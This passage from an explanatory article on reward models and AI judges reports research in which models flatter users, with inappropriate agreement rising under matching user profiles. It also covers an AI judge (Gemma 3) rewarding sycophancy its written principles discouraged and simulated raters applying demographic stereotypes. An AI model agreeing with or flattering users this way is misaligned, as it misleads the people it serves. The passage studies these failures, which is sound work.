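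The models seem to have applied stereotypes about who takes offense. Women rated the comments' offensiveness almost the same as everyone else did, yet giving the models a female profile raised their ratings by about 4% of the scale. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average by about 5% of the scale, but a Black profile raised the models' ratings by 8%. Models with only pretraining did not show the same uneven harm, which suggests that later training introduced it. Some groups had few raters per text, but the researchers checked their comparisons with measures that allow for this.

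Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, found less consistent effects with five smaller open models. When the task was to identify emotions in people's accounts of events, giving the person's age improved one model's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, but every profile the researchers tried made two other models worse. Across tasks, the best results usually came from one to three traits, and the full profile did worse. Part of this pattern comes from searching for the best result. Eight traits form 56 different sets of three but only one set of eight, so a set of three has many more chances to do well by luck.

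Simulated raters are therefore a poor replacement for the people missing from a dataset. They are least reliable for some of the groups developers would most want to add, and errors in the simulated ratings would look like those groups' real opinions.

### Judges that follow written principles

Developers can also have an AI judge compare replies using a constitution, a document of principles for how a model should behave. This makes the intended values public, but the judge may not apply them as written.

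Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested this with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. They turned it into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three open models ranked replies under the constitution's guidance and also scored each reply on the criteria. The researchers then found the weights that best predicted the rankings:

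reward = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

In the rankings by Google's Gemma 3, sycophancy had a positive weight, so the model rewarded behavior its instructions discouraged. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Overlapping criteria can affect these weights, and sycophantic replies may be warm in ways the other criteria miss. Still, the result suggests that written principles do not fully replace whatever a judge learned earlier.

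This method lets developers see such a weight and change it. Gaebler and colleagues asked models for feedback on the same text after the user said they liked or disliked it. Penalizing sycophancy more heavily made the two ratings more similar for all three models, including on kinds of text left out of training. But this works only for behaviors that someone thought to put on the list.

The wording of the criteria can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a small Llama model with a guide that promoted the value and another with a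 guide that promoted its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the guides that promoted the values and 36.9% with those that promoted their opposites. For supportiveness, the difference was 6 percentage points. The team had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

An AI judge has never received exam results, so it learned what a comforting reply is from people's writing, from the raters whose preferences shaped its earlier training, and from the people who wrote its instructions. In Occhipinti and colleagues' comparison, models with only pretraining generally matched the oldest raters best, while most instruction-trained models matched the youngest, which suggests that the later training matters. An AI judge doesn't get tired or fear losing pay, but it may still reproduce labels from people who did.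 It is also always a third party to the user's feelings.

### What more personal rewards cost

Separate rewards require enough data from each group, and small groups supply little. If ten people judge a pair of replies, a group that makes up 30% of the pool contributes about three of the ten. In the exam example, if three raters from the smaller group voted, the majority would still favor the warm reply 22% of the time. A reward model can combine evidence from many pairs, but this works only if people in the group disagree with others in a consistent way.

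Existing models are also worse at predicting what small communities prefer. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 language models on predicting which replies thousands of Reddit communities would prefer. With about four options per question, the most accurate model was right only 40% of the time, and accuracy fell for communities with fewer subscribers. Lin and Wei propose communities as a compromise between one reward for everyone and one for each person, since individuals provide even less data.

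Developers must also record who each rater is, which many datasets do not do. Religion, race and political views are sensitive, and a combination of ordinary traits can identify someone, as it could for many of the people in POPQUORN. Some methods infer groups from people's choices instead of asking about their traits, but the members of such a group might share a culture or might just have been in a hurry. With personal rewards, a record of when someone wants comfort can also reveal a lot about their life.

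Personalization can make flattery worse even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with or without a short profile of the imaginary user. Adding a matching profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of a different person had little effect. The increase with a matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found more agreement when models had a memory profile of the user, though GPT 5.1 showed no increase. A chatbot can adapt to a person without agreeing with them, for example by phrasing a warning about the furious email in the gentle tone the student prefers.

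With any of these methods, someone still has to decide how much each person's ratings count, and collecting more ratings would not show which weights are fair.
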